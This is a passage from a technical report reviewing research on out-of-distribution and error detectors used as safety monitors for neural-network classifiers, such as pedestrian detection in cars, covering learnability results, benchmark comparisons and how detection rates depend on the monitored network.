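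"Not learnable" is also a weaker result than it sounds. The monitor that accepts [0, 1] catches half of the overlapping inputs without flagging any familiar ones, and many engineers would be glad to have it. It fails Fang's test because the test requires a monitor to be close to the best possible for every α, and this one is close only for some. If a carmaker is confident that fewer than half of its inputs will be unfamiliar, this monitor is the best possible one in the example. But that depends on how the unfamiliar inputs are spread. If they all fell within [0.9, 1], flagging that range would be slightly better even if only one input in ten were unfamiliar, with an error of 0.09 instead of 0.10.

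Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every scenario, and that different scenarios need different algorithms. This is close to the no-free-lunch argument about monitors, but it concerns methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs and does not cover hazards or safety cages.

### Conditions under which detectors exist

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a monitor may be unable to learn to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones even when the two never overlap. Fang and colleagues had already shown this for limited families of monitors, and Garov and Chaudhuri extend the result to all monitors. Suppose the correct rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and every unfamiliar input equals that number. After any finite number of training examples, infinitely many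 numbers could still be the exception. To be sure of catching it, the monitor has to flag practically every number that was not in its training examples, which includes practically every new familiar input.

If a share α of inputs is unfamiliar, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in at least one case where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. When one input in ten is unfamiliar, that limit is 0.09, while a monitor that never raises the alarm has an error of 0.10.

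Garov and Chaudhuri's positive result comes from a distinction between uniform and non-uniform learning. With a uniform guarantee, a carmaker could fix the number of training images before collecting any, and that number would be enough whichever of the possible distributions was the real one. With a non-uniform guarantee, the algorithm keeps requesting images until it has enough, and is certain to stop eventually. The finished detector is just as accurate, but nobody can give an upper limit on the number of images in advance, because it depends on the unknown distribution.

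Their own no-free-lunch theorem concerns uniform learning. Suppose that there are collections of images of any size for which the set of cases includes every way of sorting the images into familiar and unfamiliar. Suppose also that the set doesn't restrict how probability is spread within the familiar and unfamiliar regions. Then no fixed number of training images is enough for every case. As with error patterns, the fact that some images are familiar gives no information about the others.

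Detectors become possible once the developer can assume more. The table gives the results for inputs with two or more dimensions.

| Assumption about the inputs | Is there a detector with a non-uniform guarantee? | Is there one with a uniform guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not in general | Not in general |
| A gap of known width between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
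| No overlap, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not in general | Not in general |
| No overlap, the familiar region is convex, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes | Not in general, even with a known maximum size |

The detector for the second row accepts everything within the known distance of a training example. If familiar inputs lie in [0, 1] and unfamiliar ones in [2, 3], a developer who knows the gap is wider than 0.9 may need only one example. With a training example at 0.6, the detector accepts everything from −0.3 to 1.5, which includes all the familiar inputs and none of the unfamiliar ones.

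A smooth density has a similar effect to a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri require Hölder continuity, which limits how quickly a density can change, and the developer has to know the limit. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and the density of the unfamiliar inputs is smooth, that density must rise gradually from zero at the edge of the familiar region, so few unfamiliar inputs lie close to familiar ones. A detector can then accept a small neighbourhood around each training example. If the density of the familiar inputs is smooth instead, few of them lie near the edge, and the detector can reject everything outside the regions where training examples are dense.

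A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The corresponding detector accepts everything that lies between its training examples. This works well for single numbers. With 99 random examples from [0, 1], the range from smallest to largest leaves out 2 per cent of the interval on average. The detector can fail badly in two dimensions. Suppose the familiar region is a disc and nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on its rim. However many examples the detector receives, joining them gives a polygon inside the disc that misses the rest of the rim. Familiar inputs cannot concentrate on the rim in this way if their distribution has a density.

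Convexity is a poor assumption for photographs. The average of two street scenes looks like a double exposure, which no working car camera would produce. Guérin and colleagues also cite a finding by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that new images are almost never weighted averages of the training images, because images have so many dimensions. A detector that treated only such averages as familiar would flag almost every new frame.

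Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors made from standard fully connected networks, OOD detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but the number of possible pictures is enormous, about 10^30 even for black-and-white pictures of ten by ten pixels. The obvious detector with a guarantee for every case without overlap accepts only pictures identical to a training picture, and even at this size it would need on the order of 10^30 training pictures.

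The most plausible of these assumptions is that there is a gap between the training data and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues expect one when unfamiliar images differ from the training data in both content and style, as photographs differ from handwritten digits. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because the data in common tests have convenient properties of this kind. But the developer has to know how wide the gap is, which depends on what other inputs the system will receive and can't be learned from the training data. Someone therefore still has to think about the streets where the car will drive, even though OOD detection was supposed to make that unnecessary.

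### Perfect OOD detection and missed errors

Even a detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would miss some of the network's errors, because networks also err on familiar inputs. Guérin and colleagues measured how many errors such a detector would miss. They used three collections of small images as the familiar data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 show everyday objects and animals, and SVHN shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new kinds of object, three contained the original test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained the test images after adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to deceive a network. Using two network designs with each pairing gave 54 scenarios.

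In each scenario, a simulated perfect OOD detector flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones, which was possible because the source of each image was known. In the 18 scenarios with new objects, its median detection rate for the network's errors was below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7 per cent of them. When the unfamiliar images were altered versions of the test images, it missed a larger share of the errors, and many of its alarms were for correct outputs.

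The figure of 0.93 depends heavily on the share of test images that are unfamiliar. Suppose a network is wrong on 6 per cent of familiar images and always wrong on new kinds of object. If half of all images show new objects, a perfect OOD detector catches 94 per cent of the errors. If only one image in a hundred shows a new object, it catches 14 per cent, because most errors occur on familiar images. Driving mostly on ordinary streets is more like the second case.

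Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, in pairs, across the 54 scenarios. The results for recognising unfamiliar images differed from those for catching errors. For example, Outside-the-Box, a monitor that flags an image when the network's internal response falls outside the range recorded in training, had clearly the highest detection rate for errors but did not stand out in the same way at recognising unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it recognises unfamiliar images could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

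Guérin and colleagues also conclude that a monitor meant to catch errors should not learn what a safe image looks like from training images the network misclassified. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector ought to treat even these as familiar, because they are training data. Leaving such images out raised the average detection rate of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77, while the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small, but it was consistent enough across the scenarios that it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

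OOD detectors can still be useful. Guérin and colleagues point out that most can serve as error detectors without modification, and that researchers only need to score them differently. Researchers disagree, however, about whether errors are the right target. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and contrast earlier work, which looked for new classes of object, with recent arguments for detecting failures. For a safety monitor, errors are the clearer choice because the network's mistakes are what endanger the pedestrian.

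### What existing detectors measure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual detectors do not measure unfamiliarity. Most rely on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Some check whether the classifier's features, the numbers it computes just before choosing a label, are far from those of the training images. Others check whether the classifier is uncertain which label to choose. But an image from a different distribution can have features close to those of the training images and receive a confident label.

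Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats, as expected, because nothing in its training required it to tell the two apart. The researchers scored the pictures by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class of training images, allowing for how widely the training features spread in each direction. The scores gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. When the network labels a dog as a cat, the image is unfamiliar and the label is wrong, so missing it is a failure on either definition of the monitor's task.

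That experiment used a single network with only three classes, and results vary with the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) attributes over 20 per cent of the variation in detection performance across 56 models to how particular models and methods combine. Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. For each network, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two on difficult test sets. With the largest network they tried, pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's error was still over 5 per cent. They call this error irreducible, which goes a little too far, because a non-linear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

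Li and colleagues' experiment on choosing features is more direct evidence against a general-purpose detector. Mahalanobis distance uses all of a network's features, and many of them are irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. When the researchers kept only the most useful combinations of features, chosen with the help of the unfamiliar images, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so a developer would have to know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect before choosing the features.

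Detectors based on uncertainty had different problems. Many familiar ImageNet pictures show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable and the network is uncertain. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty to distinguish these pictures from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. With the threshold set so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed without an alarm, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed, averaged over tests with 14 models.

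The same thing happened with text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3 per cent of the time on familiar data. But with the same kind of threshold, more than 92 per cent of inputs from two other datasets passed as familiar.

The results on uncertainty are weaker evidence about safety monitors than the results on features. Li and colleagues show that uncertainty is a poor measure of unfamiliarity, but it could still be a fair measure of error. A network that is uncertain about a picture with several objects may well be about to give a wrong label, so an alarm can be useful even though the picture is familiar. One of the two text datasets, SNLI, requires the same judgement about pairs of sentences as the training data. The model may judge many of those pairs correctly, and an error monitor should let the correct ones pass.

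Another approach estimates the probability density of the training data, without using a classifier, and treats inputs with low density as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why this can fail. Whether x is more likely to be familiar or unfamiliar depends on the ratio of its density under D_out to its density under D_in, and only its density under D_in can be estimated from the training data. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. The inputs −3 and 3 have the same density under D_in, so a density-based detector gives them the same score. But if both kinds of input are equally common, 3 is about 55 times more likely to be unfamiliar than familiar, while −3 is about 3,000 times more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar.

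### Replies to the criticism

The only published response to Li and colleagues found for this report partly supports them. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), independent researcher Vishnu Bindu Balachandran found that some apparent failures of OOD detectors come from faulty tests. A detector for documents scored an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than guessing, when memos were the supposedly unfamiliar class. But the network had been trained on memos, and the examples used to fit the detector included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911.

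This fault cannot explain the result for dogs, since the network in that experiment had never trained on them. Balachandran also found a gap like the one between Li's oracle and real detectors. In 19 correctly constructed tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs reached an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted to familiar data alone closed the gap. The network's responses to the two kinds of input usually differed, but the detectors could not determine which differences mattered.

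In an older paper, *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend a modified form of density-based detection. They accept that low density alone has failed as a test with deep networks, but argue that comparing the density under D_in with the density under a stand-in for D_out is a principled method. The ratio of the two is the quantity that Bayes' rule requires, so Li's objection to plain density does not apply to it. Wischik and co-authors (2024) take the two densities from a language model before and after specialised training. The model before specialised training serves as the stand-in because it has learned from so much text outside the specialised domain. How well the ratio works depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive.

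Li and colleagues tested what happens when unfamiliar inputs look little like the examples used in training. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. The classifier assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they look like cups. It failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

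A related technique, outlier exposure, trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of outside images. In tests, it improved the detection of most new kinds of object but not of handwritten digits, which look quite unlike the outside images. It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects under changed conditions. The carmaker's monitor could therefore become better at detecting strange objects while the network misses more pedestrians in the rain.

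## Does a monitor that works on one system work on another?

Only experiments can show how well monitors carry over between the systems people build. Researchers have varied the kind of failure, the network, the dataset and the code base between tests. The same fitted monitor can stay in place when only the kind of failure changes, but engineers have to refit any monitor that reads the network's internal activity when the network changes, because the new network has different neurons. Most of the evidence is therefore about monitoring methods rather than one fitted monitor that works on every system.

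### Changing the kind of failure

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of three monitors on a small image classifier. ALOOC learns to reconstruct familiar images and flags images it reconstructs badly. Outside-the-Box, which Guérin and colleagues also tested, checks the network's internal response. ODIN adjusts the network's confidence to widen the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, then flags images with low confidence.

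The researchers trained the classifier on either German traffic signs or CIFAR-10, a set of images of everyday objects and animals. They built 79 test sets that mixed ordinary images with unfamiliar ones of five kinds: new classes, noise, severe sensor failures such as a black image, shifts such as snow or fog, and adversarial attacks. They tuned the monitors only on familiar images, because nobody knows in advance what inputs a system will receive.

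They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 for a monitor that is always wrong to 1 for one that is always right. Let d be the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor flags and a the share of familiar images that it flags. Let π be the share of test images that are unfamiliar and q the share of all test images that it flags. Then

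MCC = (d − a) × √( π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)) )

For a monitor that raises alarms at random, d − a is zero, so the coefficient is zero too. In the tests with new classes, the coefficients ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. Outside-the-Box had one of the two best results, with a network trained on German signs and Belgian signs as the new ones. It flagged about 90 per cent of the Belgian signs but also 61 per cent of the German ones, which is too many false alarms for use in a car.

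ODIN had the best coefficient on more test sets than the other two monitors, but a statistical test on the ranks found no significant difference among the three. This does not show that they are equally good, and many of the 79 test sets are altered copies of the same two image collections.

The result also depends on using one threshold per monitor. With the traffic-sign network, ODIN gave practically every image the same verdict, whether or not the image was familiar, so its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was bound to be near zero. The published figures don't make clear which verdict it was. On one test set, the figures for ALOOC and Outside-the-Box imply that about 80 per cent of the images were unfamiliar, while ODIN's imply 17 per cent, which suggests that the labels "positive" and "negative" were swapped in ODIN's row. Swapping the labels for both the verdicts and the true answers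 doesn't change the MCC, so the overall comparison may still be valid, but the individual error rates are less safe to quote.

The study is weak evidence about what these methods could do with a well-chosen threshold, but better evidence about how a monitor performs off the shelf. A developer who doesn't know the hazards can only use familiar data to set a threshold. Ferreira and colleagues set theirs this way, and their monitors performed poorly against nearly every hazard. The monitors also made results worse on ordinary images. On familiar signs, the traffic-sign classifier scored an MCC of 0.96 on its own, but between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor could cancel its answers.

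### Changing the network

A measure that covers all thresholds gives more favorable results. Developers had mostly tested each monitor on a scenario and a metric of their own choosing, so Henriksson, Berger and colleagues proposed a fixed set of test cases and metrics in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), which calls monitors "supervisors". Their simplest example is a monitor that takes the softmax output, the probabilities a classifier assigns to its classes, and subtracts the highest one from 1 to get a suspicion score.

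Henriksson and colleagues tested the monitor on VGG16, a convolutional network that classified 91.9 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly, and used pictures from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 0.857, which means that an unfamiliar picture received a more suspicious score than a familiar one about six times in seven. The two collections share some classes, such as animals and vehicles, so no monitor could have separated them completely. Henriksson and colleagues also cite a thesis by Landgren and Tranheden, which compared the information in different layers of several networks and concluded that each network may need its own monitor.

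A monitor's performance also depends on how well the network is trained. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, trained VGG16 and a more modern network, DenseNet, in three ways each and saved a copy every ten passes through the training data. On each copy they ran the softmax monitor and OpenMax, which compares a network's output with the pattern typical of each class and adds an extra class for the unknown. The softmax monitor reached an AUROC of 0.805 on the least accurate of the six final networks, which classified 86.1 per cent of test images correctly, and 0.875 on the most accurate, which classified 94.6 per cent correctly. Across the saved copies, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy.

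This helps general methods, since a carmaker that improves its network may also get a better monitor without extra work. But the trend has exceptions. One change to the training of VGG16 raised its accuracy from 91.2 to 91.95 per cent but lowered the softmax monitor's AUROC from 0.845 to 0.814. At a fixed false alarm rate, the monitor also missed more unfamiliar images on the most accurate copies of the network. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training images and becomes overconfident about others.

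*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) extended an earlier study by adding ODIN, two more networks and two more sets of unfamiliar images. All four networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with the same settings. The table gives ODIN's AUROC on the most accurate copy of each network. WRN-28 and WRN-40 are versions of the Wide ResNet design with different numbers of layers.

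| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.874 | 0.972 | 0.955 |
| VGG16 | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.055 |
| WRN-28 | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.998 |
| WRN-40 | 0.878 | 0.894 | 0.835 |

The choice of network hardly affects ODIN's performance on Tiny ImageNet but greatly affects it on random noise. To catch 95 per cent of the noise images, ODIN would have to reject 0.5 per cent of familiar images with WRN-28 and 99.8 per cent with VGG16. Its AUROC with VGG16 was 0.055, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it nearly always rated noise as less suspicious than real photographs. Henriksson and colleagues explain that noise produced stronger activations in VGG16 than its training images did, which made the network more confident about noise.

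An engineer who knew this could reverse the score for VGG16 and detect noise very well. The same change would ruin the monitor's results on WRN-28, and on VGG16 for the other two image sets. The fix requires information specific to one network and one kind of failure.

Even among saved copies whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 10 per cent on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 per cent on house numbers. Poorly chosen settings could explain some of this for ODIN and OpenMax, but not for the softmax monitor, which also varied and has no settings. A carmaker that retrains its pedestrian-detection network and gets the same accuracy therefore cannot assume that the monitor still works as well as before.

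The ranking of the methods was no more stable. In the earlier study, OpenMax beat the softmax monitor on five of the six final networks and lost on the most accurate one. In the extended study, it lost to the softmax monitor on Tiny ImageNet with all four networks. Across the twelve combinations of network and unfamiliar data, ODIN had the highest AUROC in six, the softmax monitor in five and OpenMax in one. Henriksson and colleagues point out that OpenMax was designed for a single threshold, so a measure covering all thresholds puts it at a disadvantage.

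### Changing the dataset

SINTEF's SafetyCage detector is meant to catch wrong outputs on familiar kinds of input, so it doesn't rely on unfamiliarity, which is a poor guide to error. Johnsen and Remonato tested it on a plain network with two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 neurons, and ten output neurons. The detector uses the network's pre-activations, which are the weighted sums of inputs that each neuron computes before transforming them and passing on the result.

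For each class, the detector's record of correctly classified training images consists of the mean μ of the pre-activations z and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the values vary and how far they vary together. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the detector measures how far the image's pre-activations lie from that class's record:

U = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

This is the Mahalanobis distance, in its squared form. The detector turns it into a p-value,

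p = 1 − F(U)

where F(U) is the share of correctly classified images expected to lie closer than U. A small p therefore means that few correct outputs lie so far out, and the detector raises an alarm when p falls below a chosen level α.

The function F can come from theory or from data. If pre-activations followed a normal distribution, U would follow a chi-squared distribution, and the false alarm rate would equal α. Johnsen and Remonato tried the chi-squared F on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the last hidden layer. With α at 5 per cent, the detector flagged 23 per cent of correct outputs. The distances were far from chi-squared, and the best results required an α of about two in a hundred billion. When the researchers instead took F from the distances measured in training, the detector flagged about 5 per cent of correct outputs at the 5 per cent level, and 57 per cent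 of the errors. The theoretical false alarm rate depended on an assumption that was false for this network, and the researchers could only discover that by testing.

With the retuned chi-squared version, the detector flagged 117 of the network's 196 errors, or 60 per cent, and 526 of its 9,804 correct outputs, or 5.4 per cent. Only about 18 per cent of its alarms were right, but the network was wrong on just 2 per cent of the images, so a flagged output was about nine times as likely to be wrong as the average output. Johnsen and Remonato seem to have chosen α on the same 10,000 test images, which would make these figures a little optimistic.

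They then trained the same network design on CIFAR-10, where it was right only 49 per cent of the time, and the detector did about as well as guessing. The detector's MCC on MNIST was 0.31. With the same detection and false alarm rates on a network that erred half the time, it would have risen to 0.58, so the metric does not explain the poor result on CIFAR-10.

Both the images and the quality of the classifier changed between these tests. Johnsen and Remonato deliberately left the classifier's design untuned for CIFAR-10 to see how the detector performed with a poor classifier. Separating the two effects would also require testing the same detector with a good classifier on CIFAR-10 and a poor one on MNIST.

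The available evidence suggests that the detector's performance depends on the classifier. When Johnsen and Remonato plotted the last hidden layer's responses to the digits 1 and 8, the two classes formed separate groups, and the errors tended to lie at the edges. The detector relies on this pattern. The responses to automobiles and ships in CIFAR-10 overlapped, with correct and incorrect outputs mixed throughout. A network that has not learned to tell a car from a ship has no typical response to either, so its errors don't look unusual.

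Error detection can work on CIFAR-10. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) reran a monitor called SelfChecker on a convolutional network that classified 80 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images correctly. SelfChecker flagged 1,251 of 1,955 errors (64 per cent) and 239 of 8,045 correct outputs (3 per cent). Both rates are slightly better than SafetyCage's on the much easier digits. But the method and the network both differ, so the comparison cannot show how SafetyCage would have done with a better classifier.

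Nobody would put a network with 49 per cent accuracy in a car, but a good network can still be inaccurate under particular conditions, as Guérin's experiment with brightened pictures showed. If this kind of detector becomes unreliable wherever the classifier does, it will work worst in the difficult conditions for which the carmaker bought it. Johnsen and Remonato's experiment gives reason to worry about this but did not test it.

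In 2025 SINTEF's team published a successor, SPARDACUS, which addresses this weakness by recording how neurons respond to wrong outputs as well as correct ones. For each class and layer, it finds the combination of neurons that best separates the two sets of responses, then calculates p-values along that line. Johnsen and colleagues tested it on a good and a poor classifier, with different datasets, and report that it did about as well as two leading methods. They also found that the output layer was the most valuable for detecting errors and that adding the hidden layers did not necessarily help. This weakens the case for a method promoted for its ability to use every layer, and favours simpler monitors that use only the network's final output.

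SPARDACUS also needs examples of wrong outputs to learn from. The more accurate the pedestrian network is, the fewer errors it makes, and the harder its developers must work to collect enough of them.

### Changing the code base

Working with other people's software is a more mundane obstacle. Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce two recently published error detectors and run each on the other's data. SelfChecker, made for images, compares the activity in each layer with activity recorded in training to infer which class that layer indicates. It raises an alarm if most of the selected layers indicate a different class from the network's final answer. DeepInfer, made for tabular data such as bank records, works backwards through the network from a condition on the output to conditions on the input, and counts how many of these a new input violates.

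The researchers could reproduce SelfChecker's results, but its package contained only one model. DeepInfer's package contained 29, and they could reproduce the results for the eight that predict house prices or diabetes but not for the 21 that deal with bank customers or credit. Some scripts omitted a branch of the code, and others read precomputed values from a file. The researchers had to ask DeepInfer's developers what had happened.

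Neither tool would run on the other's kind of data. DeepInfer stopped with an error because an image did not have the dimensions it expected, and SelfChecker failed when it tried to estimate probability densities from the tabular models. Pinconschi and colleagues got SelfChecker to work with a small correction to its density estimate. They moved DeepInfer's conditions from the input to a layer inside the network and skipped the layers it could not handle, which is close to designing a new method. The limits lay largely in the implementations, since the papers' descriptions do not restrict either method to one kind of data.

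A third tool, Prophecy, ran on both kinds of data without modification. It uses decision trees to learn which patterns of neuron values accompany right and wrong outputs. On CIFAR-10 it caught fewer than one error in ten, because the network made few mistakes on its training images and so gave Prophecy few examples of failure to learn from. When the researchers gave it a balanced mixture of right and wrong outputs, it caught nearly three errors in four, with a false alarm rate of 18 or 19 per cent. A tool that runs on a new system may therefore still miss most of the errors there.

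Pinconschi and colleagues rank DeepInfer first overall, but their counts do not support the ranking. Their table for CIFAR-10 lists 3,938 detected errors and 463 missed ones for DeepInfer, a total of 4,401, although the classifier made only 1,955 errors. The numbers add up if the columns for detected errors and false alarms were swapped. In that case, the modified DeepInfer caught 76 per cent of the errors and also flagged 49 per cent of the correct outputs. The mistake is easy to make because, as the researchers note, some developers call a correct prediction "positive" and others call an error "positive". DeepInfer's published tables appear to mix the two. Anyone choosing a monitor from published scores has to check which outcomes were counted as positive.

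### Rankings across many settings

Larger benchmarks can show whether these reversals are limited to a few methods. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared about twenty ways of scoring how suspicious an input is on two networks. They used a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer, a newer design, pretrained on a large image collection and then adapted to the task. Each network learned CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader groups, and the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The researchers sorted the unfamiliar image sets into near, middle and far by how closely each set resembled the training images.

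They ranked the methods by how many errors remain as a system accepts more outputs, starting with the least suspicious. For each setting, they identified the group of methods that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best.

For unfamiliar images, the best group of methods depended on the setting. On the convolutional network, scores based on the size of the network's raw outputs did well when the unfamiliar images were close to the training data. As the images became less similar and the classes more numerous, the best methods were those that measure where an image lies relative to the typical features of a class or to the boundary between classes. Those methods did less well on the transformer. Two others did well throughout: GradNorm, which uses the gradients an image produces in the network, and a method that measures how badly a compressed description of the training features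 reproduces those of a new image.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how each network arranges its features. When a convolutional network has learned many classes, images of the same class have nearly identical features, clustered tightly around the class average. An unfamiliar image tends to fall between these clusters, so its distance from the nearest average helps identify it as unfamiliar. The transformer keeps more of the structure it learned beforehand, and its clusters are looser. Measuring how tightly a network's features cluster could therefore help an engineer choose a method. The explanation is based on only two networks and still needs testing on others.

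The results for errors on familiar images were different. Simple scores based on the network's own probabilities were in the leading group for both networks and across the different numbers of classes. One of these scores is the highest softmax probability, which Henriksson's simplest monitor also uses. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a method is worth trying on every system. It also fits the suspicion that uncertainty, though a poor measure of unfamiliarity, could be a fair measure of error.

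Even here, one design choice depended on the task. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times on the same image, with different neurons switched off at random, and combines the answers. On familiar images, where a lower score is better, the best score for CIFAR-10 was 3.9 without it and 4.5 with it. For the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the order was reversed, at 97.1 without it and 91.4 with it. Most of the gap between the two datasets' scores presumably comes from the classifiers, since a network that makes more errors leaves more of them to catch. The top-ranked method may also raise too many false alarms for use in a car, because the ranking only compares methods with one another.

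The earlier benchmarks that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier review show a similar split. Yang and co-workers found in 2022 that the best detectors of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 were not the best on CIFAR-100. In the same year, Jaeger and co-workers compared how well methods detect failures of any kind and found that the highest softmax probability often beat more elaborate scores.

Medical images are a harder test of whether a monitor's lead carries over, because they look nothing like the photographs on which researchers develop most monitors. Bungert and co-workers (2023) studied errors in four kinds of medical image, from skin lesions to lung scans, and found that no advanced method consistently beat the highest softmax probability. A version of that score with Monte Carlo dropout did best on average, though results varied widely with the dataset and the kind of shift. Gutbrod and co-workers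 (2025) ran 24 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 14 medical datasets. Methods that had done well on ordinary photographs often failed, and those that use a network's internal features mostly did better than those that use its probabilities.

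## When does a better detector make the whole system safer?

The experiments so far scored monitors on how well their alarms match a network's errors or identify unfamiliar inputs. But a carmaker installs a monitor to prevent accidents, so the monitor has to catch the errors that would cause harm, early enough for the fallback to work, without causing much harm through unnecessary interventions. A detection rate measured on another network is a poor guide to any of this.

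### Why a detection rate belongs to a pair

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, worked out the reason for ordinary programs. They consider a program and a checker, which is code that tests the program's outputs and raises an alarm if one is clearly wrong. In their example, the program calculates the sine of a number between 0 and 2, and one of the checker's rules is that no output may exceed 1. Suppose one version has a bug that produces 1.3, and another has a bug that produces 0.4 where the answer is 0.8. The rule catches all of the first version's errors but none of the second's.

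The general form is short. Let θ(x) be the probability that a component fails in situation x, and C(x) the probability that the monitor flags the failure if it happens. With E for the average over all the situations the system meets,

detection rate = E[θ(x) C(x)] / E[θ(x)]

The detection rate is an average of C(x), weighted by how often the component fails in each situation. The monitor's designers can change C(x), but θ(x) depends on the component. A new component can therefore move the detection rate anywhere between the lowest and highest values of C(x), even if C(x) stays the same.

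Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car spends half its time in daylight and half in the dark. Its pedestrian network errs on 1 per cent of daylight frames and 3 per cent of dark ones. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the daylight errors and 50 per cent of the others. An engineer who averages the two results gets 70 per cent. The true detection rate is 60 per cent, because three quarters of the errors happen in the dark. Popov and Strigini express the gap as a covariance, which measures how far θ and C rise and fall together:

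P(undetected failure) = E[θ] (1 − E[C]) − cov(θ, C)

In the example, the two averages alone predict undetected errors on 0.6 per cent of frames. The covariance is −0.2 percentage points, so the real figure is 0.8 per cent. Engineers who measure the component and the monitor separately learn the averages but not the covariance or its sign, so they can't treat the estimate from the averages as an upper limit.

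A detection rate measured in testing can hold in normal use when the mix of failures stays the same. Popov and Strigini give the example of computer faults caused by cosmic rays. Engineers can collect such faults quickly by exposing the computer to stronger radiation. If that radiation is of the same types and strikes the same places as in normal use, the checker's detection rate should hold. Nobody has a comparable argument for design faults. A checker's record on planted bugs may be unrelated to its record on real ones, and the same worry applies to a monitor tested on pictures with artificial fog.

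### A better controller in a less safe car

Suppose a carmaker switches to a better driving network but keeps the same monitor, which tracks the distance to the vehicle ahead. The numbers in the table are invented, and both versions of the car drive equally far.

| Dangerous errors | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Braking too late behind another car (the monitor catches all of these) | 90 | 8 |
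| Turning into a cyclist alongside (the monitor catches none) | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 40% |
| Accidents that remain | 10 | 12 |

Version 2 makes a fifth as many dangerous errors, yet the car has 20 per cent more accidents. A carmaker that assumed the monitor would still catch 90 per cent of errors would expect 2 accidents instead of 12. Version 2 would lead to fewer accidents than version 1 only if the monitor caught more than half of version 2's dangerous errors.

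The car became more dangerous because the number of errors that the monitor cannot catch rose from 10 to 12. The lower detection rate did no harm in itself. If version 2 had made one late-braking error and nine turning errors, the rate would have fallen to 10 per cent, but the car would have had one accident fewer than before.

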